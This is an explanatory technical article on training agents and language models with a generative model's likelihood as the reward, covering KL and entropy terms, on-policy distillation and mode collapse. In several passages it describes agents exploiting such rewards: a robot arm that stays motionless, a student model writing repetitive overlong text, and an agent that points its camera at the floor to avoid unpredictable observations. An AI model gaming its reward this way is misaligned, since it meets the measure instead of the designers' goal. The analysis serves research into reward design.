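# What agents learn when a generative model's likelihood is the reward

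## What does it mean to reward an agent with a generative model's likelihood?

A likelihood reward is a reinforcement learning reward that comes from a generative model. The model has learned what certain data look like, such as videos of skilled play, recordings of people moving, or text. During the agent's training, the model assigns a probability to something the agent did or caused, and the agent gets more reward when that probability is higher. Researchers have trained simulated robots, game players and language models this way. Such a model is often easy to obtain for tasks where nobody knows how to write down a reward. The risk is that training tends to push an agent towards results that are probable under the model but not good.

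### Agents, policies and trajectories

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called a policy, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A trajectory is the whole sequence of observations and actions in one run. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward along its trajectories.

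In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) illustrates this with a thermostat that observes the room temperature and can only switch the heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches at random, but after many runs it settles on heating when the room is cold. Many algorithms also apply a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

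The same vocabulary applies to language models. The policy is the model itself, and its actions are the tokens (words or pieces of words) it writes. Lambert explains that the whole response usually receives one reward, with no discounting.

### From the probability of a sequence to a reward at each step

A generative model is a probability distribution fitted to data. It can produce new samples, and many generative models can also compute the probability of a given sample. A model used this second way is called a density model. Training increases its log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the training data. The logarithm is convenient because the probability of a long sequence is a product of many small numbers, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

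That sum is what makes a per-step reward possible. By the chain rule of probability, for a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_T$,

$$\ln p(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

If the agent's reward at each step is the model's log-probability of that step given everything before it, the agent's total undiscounted reward is exactly the model's log-probability of the whole sequence.

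Suppose a density model is trained on the temperature logs of a well-run house, and the thermostat gets its reward from that model. Here are two invented runs of three readings each. They differ only in the last reading, when the house overheats in the second run.

| Step | Steady run: probability | Steady run: reward | Overheated run: probability | Overheated run: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
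| 2 | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −1.39 | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| Whole run | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.004 | −5.52 |

The bad run loses its reward at step 3, where the mistake happened, so the agent learns which step to change. Log-probabilities of discrete outcomes are never above zero, so a longer run tends to have a lower total, and an agent that can end a run early may gain by doing so. Some designs therefore divide the total by the run's length. The total equals the log-probability of the whole sequence only if rewards are not discounted. With a discount factor of zero, the agent optimises each step on its own and ignores what that step leads to.

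How easy these numbers are to get depends on the model. An autoregressive model, such as a language model, predicts a sequence one element at a time and produces the conditional probabilities directly. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from corrupted samples, and it yields a lower bound on the log-likelihood or, more loosely, a denoising error that stands in for it. For flow-matching models, a related family behind many recent video generators, *ReWorld* (2026) notes that training does not directly provide a log-probability and that computing the exact value takes a lot of computation. So "likelihood" in a paper's title sometimes means an approximation, which is what the agent then optimises.

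### Entropy, KL divergence and perplexity

Entropy is the average unpredictability of a distribution:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x).$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.33.

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p) = \sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

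It is zero when the two are identical, and the order matters. From the fair coin to the biased one it is 0.51 nats; the other way round it is 0.37. When $q$ describes the agent's behaviour and $p$ is the model that gives the reward, $\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p)$ goes by the name of reverse KL. It splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p) = -\,\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(x)] - H(q).$$

To reduce the divergence, an agent must raise its expected log-likelihood and keep its entropy high. *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Escontrela, Adeniji et al., 2023) bases its reward for video-trained agents on this identity, and *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan et al., 2026) uses it for language models. Without the entropy term, a likelihood reward is a different objective because it favors the single most probable sequence, which may look nothing like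 the sequences the model typically produces.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per step,

$$\exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big),$$

and it is low when the model predicts the sequence well. The steady run above has a perplexity of 2.2 and the overheated run 6.3.

### Four ways a likelihood enters the reward

Papers that reward likelihood differ in which model computes the probability and what it is the probability of, and the table sorts them by these two differences. In the formulas, $q$ is a question or prompt, $y$ the agent's output, $z$ its reasoning, $a^*$ a known good answer, $\pi$ the policy, and $R$ some other reward.

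| Use of likelihood | What receives a probability | Which model supplies it | Typical formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood under a model of expert data | What the agent did or caused, step by step | A frozen model of demonstrations, or a stronger model | $\ln p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$ |
| Certainty reward | The agent's own output | The agent itself | $\ln \pi(y \mid q)$ |
| Reference-answer reward | A known answer, after the agent's reasoning | Usually the agent itself | $\ln \pi(a^* \mid q, z)$ |
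| Penalty for straying | The agent's output, under two models | The agent and a frozen trusted model | $R - \beta\,[\ln \pi(y \mid q) - \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid q)]$ |

Escontrela and colleagues' system, VIPER, scores each new video frame the agent produces by its likelihood under a model of expert videos. The language-model counterpart is on-policy distillation, in which a small "student" model writes a response and a stronger "teacher" model scores it. In *On-Policy Distillation*, the AI company Thinking Machines describes a version where the student's reward at each token is the teacher's log-probability for that token minus the student's own.

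**Certainty** rewards use no outside information. A survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, distinguishes the log-probability of the text the model wrote from the negative entropy of its whole next-token distribution at each position. If a model puts 0.9 on one token and 0.1 on another, then writes the second, the distribution counts as confident even though the chosen token was unlikely. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) fits four certainty-based methods into one formula, which computes a confidence measure at each position, averages it over the response, and transforms the result. According to the derivation in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), rewarding log-probability makes sequences that were already likely under the current policy even more likely.

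Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, have a model write out its reasoning, then reward it according to how probable a known reference answer is given that reasoning. The model never has to produce its own answer during training. Unlike a certainty reward, this reward depends on an answer supplied from outside the model, so a confident wrong conclusion earns little.

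In the standard recipe for training language models on human preferences, as Lambert describes it, likelihood is used only to restrain the policy. The policy is trained to maximize a separate reward $R$, while a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps it close to the model it started from. The title of a 2024 paper by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, summarizes the principle.

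The KL penalty and the expert-data reward are closely related. Without $R$, only the reverse KL to the trusted model remains, which is the objective of on-policy distillation with a different trusted model. Thinking Machines report that their implementation can be a one-line change to existing code with a KL penalty, swapping the model that the penalty refers to.

A more important distinction is whether the model is frozen or still learning. With a frozen model, the agent can raise its reward only by changing its behaviour. When the reward comes from the agent's own probabilities, training can also raise it by changing those probabilities, without improving the agent's behaviour.

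### How a model-judged reward differs

A model-judged reward comes from a model prompted or trained to rate how good the behaviour is. One example is the reward model in Lambert's recipe, which learns from pairs of responses in which people marked the one they preferred. Another is a general language model given a list of grading criteria.

A generative model's likelihood and a judge's score can disagree in both directions. A density model trained on mediocre driving assigns high likelihood to mediocre driving. A brilliant, unprecedented solution is improbable under almost any model of past solutions, though a competent judge might give it full marks. Judges also make errors, but of a different kind.

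Some judges give their verdict as a probability, which makes them harder to distinguish from likelihood rewards. In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), a language model is given a problem and a solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the score is the probability it assigns to the token "Yes". *TOPReward* (2026) uses a similar method for robots. A vision-language model is given a video and a statement that the robot in it completes the task, and the reward comes from the probability of "True". *VLAW* (2026), also on robots, counts a run as a success only if the probability of "yes" exceeds 0.8, because plain yes-or-no answers accepted too many failures.

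All three are model-judged rewards in the sense used here, because the probability is assigned to a statement about the behaviour, and the behaviour itself can be highly improbable. Yang and colleagues draw the same boundary, grouping a judge's token probabilities with other evaluators that apply human criteria. *TOPReward* also tests a method closer to that boundary, which scores the probability of the entire instruction given the video. This resembles a reference-answer reward, and it was less effective than scoring the probability of "True".

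### Why people want likelihood rewards

The oldest motive is to avoid writing rewards by hand. Escontrela and colleagues say that this is laborious and often leads to undesirable outcomes, whereas videos of behaviour are plentiful. For language models, the difficulty is that a program can verify a short mathematical answer but not an essay or a long proof in prose. Kwiatkowski and colleagues want one reward that works for both kinds of answer. Log-probability is a natural candidate because language models already train on it when they learn to predict text.

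Likelihood rewards also reduce the need for human labels. No person has to compare or grade the agent's attempts, and Thinking Machines stress that on-policy distillation needs no separate reward model either. But someone still has to collect behaviour worth imitating or write reference answers. Only certainty rewards need neither, and they don't measure whether an answer is true.

A generative model's likelihood also gives a reward at every step, whereas a reward for a correct final answer can show that a model failed but not where. Thinking Machines gives an example in which a student model treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, when the right answer is zero because the ice melts. The heaviest penalties fall on the tokens that begin the misleading phrases, as one would hope. But the wrong final answer gets no penalty, because it follows predictably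 from the text before it. Under the chain rule, each step's reward is conditioned on the preceding text, including any mistakes.

This advantage belongs mainly to rewards from frozen models. Certainty rewards and reference-answer rewards usually give one number for a whole response. That number is more fine-grained than a right-or-wrong score, but it doesn't show where the error is.

### "Conservative" and "exploitable"

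People often expect an agent with a likelihood reward to be conservative. "Conservative" can mean at least three things here, and the VIPER experiments include an example of each.

- **Close to the demonstrations.** The agent does what the data show. Escontrela and colleagues tested one reward for which they took a bonus for novelty and reversed its sign, so as to keep the agent near the behaviour in the original videos.
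- **Averse to uncertainty.** The agent avoids situations whose outcome is hard to predict. Even a perfect model of a fair coin gives an average reward of −0.69 per toss, while a certain outcome gives 0. Escontrela and colleagues warn that agents may therefore prefer states in which the video model is least uncertain.
- **Inactive.** The agent does very little. When the video model learned from robot-arm footage at the full frame rate, where consecutive frames hardly differ, it gave high likelihood to standing still, and the resulting policies rarely moved.

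Staying close to demonstrations, avoiding uncertainty and staying inactive are different behaviors, and an agent can easily show one without another. An agent that stays close to demonstrations of stunt driving is not averse to uncertainty, and a motionless robot arm is far from demonstrations of an arm opening a drawer. None of the three is the same as safety, since a heater that never switches on is completely inactive but lets the pipes freeze in winter.

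A reward is exploitable if an agent can earn a lot of it through behaviour the designers did not want. The motionless arm does this, so an agent can exploit its reward by being conservative in one sense.

Researchers disagree about whether a likelihood reward from a good model can be exploited at all. Thinking Machines call reverse KL "unhackable", meaning that a low divergence always indicates behaviour the teacher would probably produce. Cui and colleagues report a case that is hard to reconcile with the practical reading of that claim. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the token probabilities of a larger model, Qwen3-4B. Afterwards, 99.4% of the student's responses to competition mathematics problems reached the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive, compared with 2.1% and none of the teacher's responses. The student's accuracy did rise, from 0.2% to 5.4%, and the same method produced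 a large gain and no severe repetition with a different teacher and student.

The two positions are compatible in theory, since the repetition would vanish if the student matched the teacher exactly. But the training objective takes the preceding text as given at each step, and once a passage has repeated itself a few times, the teacher probably predicts another repetition. The teacher's own good writing doesn't prevent this, because the teacher seldom produces such a passage itself. Cui and colleagues found that the teacher's scores favoured the student's overlong and repetitive responses even before training began.

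## What would an agent do if the model were perfect?

Even with a perfect density model, an agent that gets only a likelihood reward will not behave like the demonstrators. Suppose the model gives every trajectory exactly the probability with which the demonstrators produce it, and training finds the policy with the highest possible reward. The agent will still do the most probable thing it can every time, and it will avoid places where chance makes the next observation hard to predict. Both effects come from the objective, so the repetitive text in Cui and colleagues' experiment need not be due to flaws in the teacher model. Both effects disappear if the reward includes the right kind of entropy at the right weight.

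### A thousand flips of a weighted coin

Escontrela and colleagues illustrate the first effect with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. Someone flips it 1,000 times. The most probable sequence is 1,000 heads in a row, with a log-probability of

$$1000 \ln 0.6 \approx -511 \text{ nats}.$$

A sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails has a log-probability of

$$600 \ln 0.6 + 400 \ln 0.4 \approx -673 \text{ nats}.$$

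All heads is therefore about $10^{70}$ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads. But its probability is still only about 1 in $10^{222}$, so nobody will ever see it. Only one sequence is all heads, whereas about $5 \times 10^{290}$ sequences have exactly 600 heads. In 99.9% of experiments the number of heads falls between 550 and 650. Sequences like these form the typical set, the outcomes that samples nearly always fall in. The mode, the single most probable outcome, lies far outside it.

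An agent now chooses the result of each flip, and its reward is the model's log-probability of that result. If it picks heads with probability $q$, its average reward per flip is $q \ln 0.6 + (1-q)\ln 0.4$. This is a straight line that rises with $q$, so the maximum is at $q = 1$. An agent that imitated the coin perfectly would average −0.673 per flip, but it could raise that to −0.511 by always picking heads. A better model would not help, since this one already describes the coin exactly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that simply maximising a reward also collapses a language model into a degenerate distribution.

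An agent rewarded for coming close to the typical log-probability, here −673, instead of the highest one could still produce the same sequence every time. For example, 600 heads followed by 400 tails has exactly that log-probability, so it would earn the full reward on every run. The likelihood of a single run doesn't show whether the agent varies from run to run, so a remedy has to take account of the agent's whole distribution.

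### What the entropy term changes

Let $q$ be the distribution of trajectories that the agent produces and $p$ the distribution that the model has learned. Rearranging the earlier formula for reverse KL gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(x)] + H(q) = -\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p).$$

The right-hand side is at most zero, and it equals zero only when $q = p$. An agent that maximises expected log-likelihood plus entropy therefore copies the demonstrators' distribution, including its tails.

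Moving the entropy across shows what goes wrong without it:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(x)] = -\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p) - H(q).$$

Maximising likelihood alone rewards an agent both for matching the demonstrators and for lowering its own entropy, and these two goals can conflict. The agent that always picks heads diverges from the coin's distribution by 0.511 nats per flip, but its entropy is 0.673 nats lower than if it matched the coin, so its reward is 0.162 nats higher.

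*Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) uses a small simulation to compare what it calls the evidence objective (likelihood alone) and the divergence objective (KL). The target was the sum of two bell curves, centred at 1 and 4. The agent's distribution also had two bell curves, with adjustable centres and widths, so it could have matched the target. It did so almost exactly under the divergence objective, but under the evidence objective it shrank to an extremely sharp spike at the target's highest point.

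In practice, designers give the entropy term a weight $\beta$, and the choice matters a great deal. To find the best distribution for a given weight, add a multiplier $\lambda$ that keeps the probabilities summing to one:

$$\sum_x q(x)\ln p(x) - \beta \sum_x q(x)\ln q(x) + \lambda\Big(\sum_x q(x) - 1\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $q(x)$ to zero gives

$$\ln p(x) - \beta\,(\ln q(x) + 1) + \lambda = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q(x) \propto p(x)^{1/\beta}.$$

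*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) applies the same steps to the more general problem of maximising a reward $R$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a starting policy $\pi_0$. The optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_0 \exp(R/\beta)$, which reduces to $p^{1/\beta}$ when $R = \ln p$ and the starting policy is uniform.

For the coin, this formula gives the following results.

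| Weight β on entropy | Probability of heads | Expected heads in 1,000 flips | Average likelihood reward per flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 551 | −0.693 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 600 | −0.673 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 692 | −0.636 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 983 | −0.518 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1,000 | −0.511 |

Only a weight of 1 reproduces the coin's probabilities. A larger weight makes the agent more random than the demonstrators, and a smaller one makes it choose their most common action even more often than they did. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that an objective of this kind has a single best solution, which gives every action some probability as long as the starting policy does. The paper concludes that such regularisation prevents mode collapse, which is true in the strict sense that no probability reaches zero. At $\beta = 0.1$, however, the agent picks tails only 17 times in 1,000.

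### Which mistakes disappear and which take over

A designer may not always want an agent to copy the demonstrators exactly. Millidge and colleagues discuss a habit called probability matching. When one option pays off 90% of the time and another 10%, people often choose the worse option about 10% of the time, although they would earn more by never choosing it. Minimising a divergence produces the same habit. An agent with an entropy weight of 1 will also repeat the demonstrators' mistakes as often as they made them.

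A lower weight can make the agent keep the common behaviour and drop the rare mistakes, but whether it does depends on how varied the mistakes are. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives one example where this works and one where it doesn't, both with a perfectly trained language model.

In the first example, the data are good 100-word stories, except that each word has a 1 in 10 chance of a spelling error. A sample contains ten errors on average, and the chance of it having none is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. (Yoshida and colleagues print $10^{-100}$, which is the chance that every word is wrong.) But each word is more likely to be right than wrong, so the most probable text has no errors. A smaller entropy weight therefore reduces errors. If every word has ten equally common misspellings, a weight of 0.5 cuts the error rate from 10% of words to about 0.1%.

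In the second example, a scientific paper has $2^{100}$ equally good possible abstracts, and the data occasionally contain one of ten bad outputs instead. Because there are so many good abstracts, each one is extremely improbable. A bad output is the mode if bad data make up more than about $8 \times 10^{-30}$ of the total. If one example in a trillion is bad, a perfect model gives each bad output about $10^{17}$ times the probability of any one good abstract. Sampling from the model would still produce a bad output only once in a trillion tries.

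In this second case, the formula $p^{1/\beta}$ shows that a moderate entropy weight gives little protection. The best policy writes a bad abstract once in a trillion tries at a weight of 1, but more than 99.99% of the time at a weight of 0.5. It switches from mostly good abstracts to mostly bad ones at a weight of about 0.59. Real training might never reach that policy, since an agent can only learn to favor outputs that it tries. But junk outputs are often simple, such as an empty response or a copy of the prompt, and an agent is most likely to try simple outputs by chance.

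The mistakes are more varied in one example than in the other, and this difference also matters for physical behaviour. A reduced entropy weight should smooth out a demonstrator's hand tremor, because the tremor is different every time. But if demonstrators occasionally freeze in exactly the same pose, the same weight could make freezing the agent's main behaviour.

### Is this order of the KL divergence always mode-seeking?

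Textbooks often describe reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p)$, as mode-seeking, meaning that a policy that minimises it concentrates on a few highly probable outcomes and drops the rest. This is because each outcome's contribution to the divergence, $q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$, is weighted by how often the agent produces it. An outcome that the agent never produces adds nothing, however common it is among the demonstrators, but one that the agent produces often and the demonstrators almost never produce adds a lot.

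Suppose drivers pass a rock on the left in 49.5% of runs, pass it on the right in 49.5%, and hit it in 1%, and the policy can only commit to one outcome or choose evenly among all three. The reverse KL is 0.70 nats for committing to the left and 0.91 for choosing evenly, so the agent commits to a side. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p \Vert q)$, is infinite for committing, because the drivers sometimes do things the policy never does, and 0.36 nats for choosing evenly. A policy trained to minimise forward KL would therefore hit the rock a third of the time, which is worse than always passing on the same side.

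But this example depends on the limit on the policy. A policy that can set all three probabilities freely will match the drivers exactly, making both divergences zero. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows the same thing in a simulation. Reverse KL gave the usual mode-seeking result when the policy was a single bell curve, but either order of the divergence could recover a complicated target when the policy had a separate probability for each outcome. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) adds an exact case in which the solution to training with a reward and a reverse KL penalty is a two-mode distribution.

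So the common claim is false as a general statement about reverse KL. Training of this kind does often lose diversity, though, and GX-Chen and colleagues trace the loss to the target. With a reward $R$, a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and a penalty of weight $\beta$, the optimal policy gives two outputs the relative log-probability

$$\ln\frac{q(y_1)}{q(y_2)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1) - R(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

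At a commonly used KL penalty weight of 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better of two otherwise equal outputs $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, times as probable as the other, so a policy that solves this problem perfectly has almost no diversity left. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* states in its abstract that the shape of the target distribution depends jointly on the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty.

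*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves a related result for reasoning strategies in language models. With a fixed KL penalty, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy once that strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to $\beta$. The coin behaves the same way. Heads leads by $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$, and the probability of heads passes 99% when the entropy weight falls below about 0.09.

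Using the density model as both the source of the reward and the reference for the penalty does not prevent this. The optimum is then $p \times p^{1/\beta} = p^{1 + 1/\beta}$, which is sharper than $p$ for every finite penalty weight $\beta$. With a weight of 1, the coin comes up heads 69% of the time instead of 60%. A stronger penalty brings the agent closer to the demonstrators, but the agent never matches them exactly.

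Equally good outputs pose a separate problem. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both numbers and 0 for anything else. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually "1", which the model had favoured from the start. Their formula only partly explains this. When rewards are equal, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's ratio between the probabilities of the two answers, so a mild initial preference for "1" should have stayed mild.

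The learning process probably accounts for some of the rest. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) analyse an agent that chooses among outcomes and follows the exact gradient of its expected reward. Each outcome gets a push equal to its current probability times its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the current average. Suppose two outcomes with a reward of 1 have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 goes to failures with a reward of 0. Both good outcomes have an advantage of 0.2, but the first gets a push of 0.10 and the second only 0.06, so the first outcome's lead grows even though both have the same reward.

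Collapse is not inevitable, although Sinha and colleagues say it is, even with entropy regularisation. If every outcome had the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and the exact gradient would leave the policy unchanged. And when the objective itself includes an entropy or KL term, the optimum gives every outcome some probability, as shown above. Their experiments do suggest that typical entropy bonuses are too weak to prevent it. On a grid with several equally good regions, two existing methods with entropy regularisation put most of their probability on a single region.

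*ARMOR* (2026) reports a similar gap between theory and practice in language models. Increasing the weight on a reverse KL penalty sharply reduced the reverse KL between the policy and its reference. The forward KL fell much more slowly and remained disproportionately large, as would be expected if the policy had stopped producing some of the reference model's outputs. A language model can represent those outputs, but a policy that learns only from its own samples gets little signal about outputs it no longer produces.

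With a likelihood reward, an entropy term at full weight makes the demonstrators' distribution the optimum, though training may fail to reach it. At a lower weight, even perfect training narrows the agent's behaviour. GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to give a good answer more reward the less probable it is under the reference model, by just enough to make all good answers equally probable at the optimum. Many runs with this change produced "1" and "2" about equally often. The added term is a likelihood reward with its sign reversed, and it is safe only because a separate reward has already filtered out the bad answers.

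### Noise the agent cannot control

In the coin example, the agent decided how each flip landed. But much of what an agent observes is outside its control, and a likelihood reward works differently for that part.

In a simple example, a building has two corridors that experts use equally often. One is quiet, and the other has a lamp that is on or off at random, with equal probability, at each of 20 steps. The lamp has no effect on the task, and the agent's only choice is which corridor to enter. A perfect model gives a run through the quiet corridor a probability of 0.5. It gives a run through the other a probability of $0.5 \times 2^{-20}$, because the lamp's random state halves the probability at each step. The log-likelihoods are −0.69 and −14.56 nats, so an agent that maximises likelihood always takes the quiet corridor.

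Even if 99% of experts used the corridor with the lamp, the agent would still choose the quiet one, which would score −4.6 against about −13.9. It switches only when fewer than about one expert in a million takes the quiet corridor. Aversion to uncertainty can thus lead an agent to act differently from the demonstrations.

Even a perfect model can be exploited this way. Suppose the corridor with the lamp is the only way through, and one expert in a thousand walks with the camera pointed at the floor, where the flicker is invisible. Copying that expert loses 6.9 nats of reward but avoids losing 13.9 to the flicker, so the agent will walk through the building with its camera pointed at the floor.

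Many reinforcement learning algorithms include a bonus for entropy in the agent's actions. Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020) give the widely used A3C and SAC as examples in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*. This bonus does little in the corridors because the flicker isn't an action. With a weight of 1 on the bonus, the optimal odds of choosing the quiet corridor are the exponential of the difference in log-likelihood, which is $2^{20}$, or about a million, to 1. A weight of 20 would reduce the odds to 2 to 1 but also make the agent's choices close to random everywhere else.

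The entropy in the KL identity covers everything the density model predicts, including the lamp. In the corridor with the lamp, the flicker adds $20 \ln 2 = 13.86$ nats of entropy, which exactly offsets the reward it takes away. If observation entropy has weight $\beta$, the odds in favour of the quiet corridor are $2^{20(1-\beta)/\beta}$.

| What the agent maximises | Quiet corridor : corridor with the lamp |
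|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | always quiet |
| Likelihood + action entropy, weight 1 | 1,048,576 : 1 |
| Likelihood + observation entropy, weight 0.5 | 1,048,576 : 1 |
| Likelihood + observation entropy, weight 0.9 | 4.7 : 1 |
| Likelihood + observation entropy, weight 1 | 1 : 1 |
| Likelihood + observation entropy, weight 2 | 1 : 1,024 |

The weight has to be very close to 1. At 0.9 the agent still has a clear bias, which would grow exponentially with the length of the corridor. Above 1 the bias reverses, and the agent seeks out the lamp because the lamp is random. According to Hafner and colleagues, a designer can safely leave out observation entropy only if observations are deterministic or equally noisy wherever the agent goes. A second lamp in the quiet corridor would therefore remove the bias without any change to the reward.

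One way to include the missing term is to learn it. Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation by Predicting Observations*, train one model on the expert's observations and a second on the agent's own observations, and update the second as the agent learns. The reward at each step is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

$$r_t = \ln p_{\text{expert}}(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) - \ln p_{\text{agent}}(x_t \mid x_{t-1}).$$

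Inside the corridor with the lamp, both models predict each flicker with probability 0.5, so the reward for every flicker is $\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.5 = 0$. At the entrance, the second model pushes the agent back towards the experts' balance between the corridors. If the agent has been taking the quiet corridor 90% of the time, its next quiet run earns $\ln(0.5/0.9) = -0.59$ there, while a run past the lamp earns $\ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61$. The drawback is that the second density model adds its errors to the reward and has to track the agent's behaviour as it changes.

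Many exploration bonuses can't substitute for observation entropy because they target only one of its two components. As Millidge and colleagues explain, those components are the noise that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state of the world, and the information that observations provide about that state. A bonus for novelty or for the agent's uncertainty targets the second. For a lamp that the agent already knows is random, the second component is zero, and all 13.86 nats are noise. The bonus that Escontrela and colleagues used in one version of VIPER rewards disagreement among the predictions of a group of models. Once every model has learned that the lamp behaves like a fair coin, their predictions match, the bonus vanishes, and the agent goes back to the quiet corridor.

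A language model that writes without outside input has no such problem. Everything it observes after the prompt is text that it chose, so action entropy and observation entropy are the same quantity. This is why on-policy distillation can subtract the student's log-probability from the teacher's. The two entropies differ again when the model calls a search engine or runs a program and the reward includes the likelihood of the results. Such an agent would have a reason to prefer tools whose output is easy to predict.

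## Where do generative models give high likelihood to the wrong things?

The density models in the last section were perfect. Real ones learn from limited data, and some of the outputs they assign their highest likelihoods to are plainly wrong, such as blank images and endlessly repeated sentences. An agent rewarded for likelihood would get a high reward for producing them.

A generative model can give a bad outcome high likelihood for two reasons. The first is a degenerate mode, where the bad outcome really is the most probable one, like the run of 1,000 heads, and a more accurate model would rate it just as highly. The second is an overrating error, where the model gives an outcome far more probability than the true distribution does. Better training could fix this second problem. If the outcome is not too rare, we can tell the two apart by sampling. For example, if a translation model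 returns an empty translation once in 1,000 samples and human translators do so once in a million, the model has overrated the empty translation.

### House numbers that outscore photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow is a flow model, which turns an image into simple noise through an invertible function and can therefore compute an exact density. They then used the trained model to score images of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN, expecting a lower likelihood. They also trained a model on clothing images (FashionMNIST) and used it to score handwritten digits (MNIST). The table gives the results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means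 a higher likelihood.

| Images scored | Model of CIFAR-10 | Model of FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Its own test images | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| The other dataset (SVHN or MNIST) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| One uniform colour (grey or black) | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

Both models gave the unfamiliar dataset a higher likelihood than their own training data, and gave a blank image the highest of all. A gap of 1.075 bits per pixel value adds up to about 2,290 nats over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so a typical house-number image has around $10^{994}$ times the density of a typical test photograph.

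Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and variational autoencoders, gave the same result, and averaging five Glow models did not help. The effect only goes one way, however, because a model trained on house numbers correctly gives photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers.

By the KL identity, the average score of a set of images is their entropy (how complicated they are) plus a KL divergence (how badly the model fits them). House numbers score 2.057 bits under a model trained on house numbers, only about 0.33 bits lower than under the model trained on photographs. Because house numbers are about 1.41 bits simpler than the photographs, the photograph model still gives them a lower score, and so a higher likelihood, than it gives the photographs.

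The CIFAR-10 model doesn't produce house numbers when people sample from it. Each house number has a high density, but there are so few of them compared with all possible photographs that their total probability is negligible. From the same numbers, a penalty of 0.33 bits on each of 3,072 values, we can roughly estimate that the model would draw a house number once in $10^{307}$ samples. Training therefore puts almost no pressure on the model to correct the density, because removing so little probability would barely change the average log-likelihood of the training data. But an agent's reward depends on the density of what it produces, however small the total probability of such images.

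### Simple images score highest

Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the result to differences in variance. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but the house-number images vary less around them, so they sit closer to the centre of the distribution, where density tends to be higher. Consistent with this, fading the images towards grey raised their likelihood.

This explanation now looks incomplete. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) added a little random noise to the house-number images. Their pixel variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below the 0.06262 of the CIFAR-10 photographs, yet their likelihood fell below that of the photographs. (The paper gives the variance of the noise as 0.0064, but the change in pixel variance implies that this is its standard deviation, or about 1.6 of the 256 brightness levels.) Noise of that size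 has an entropy of about 2.8 bits per pixel value, more than the 2.389 bits per value used to encode a clean house-number image. A grainy camera could therefore reduce an agent's reward more than doing the wrong task would.

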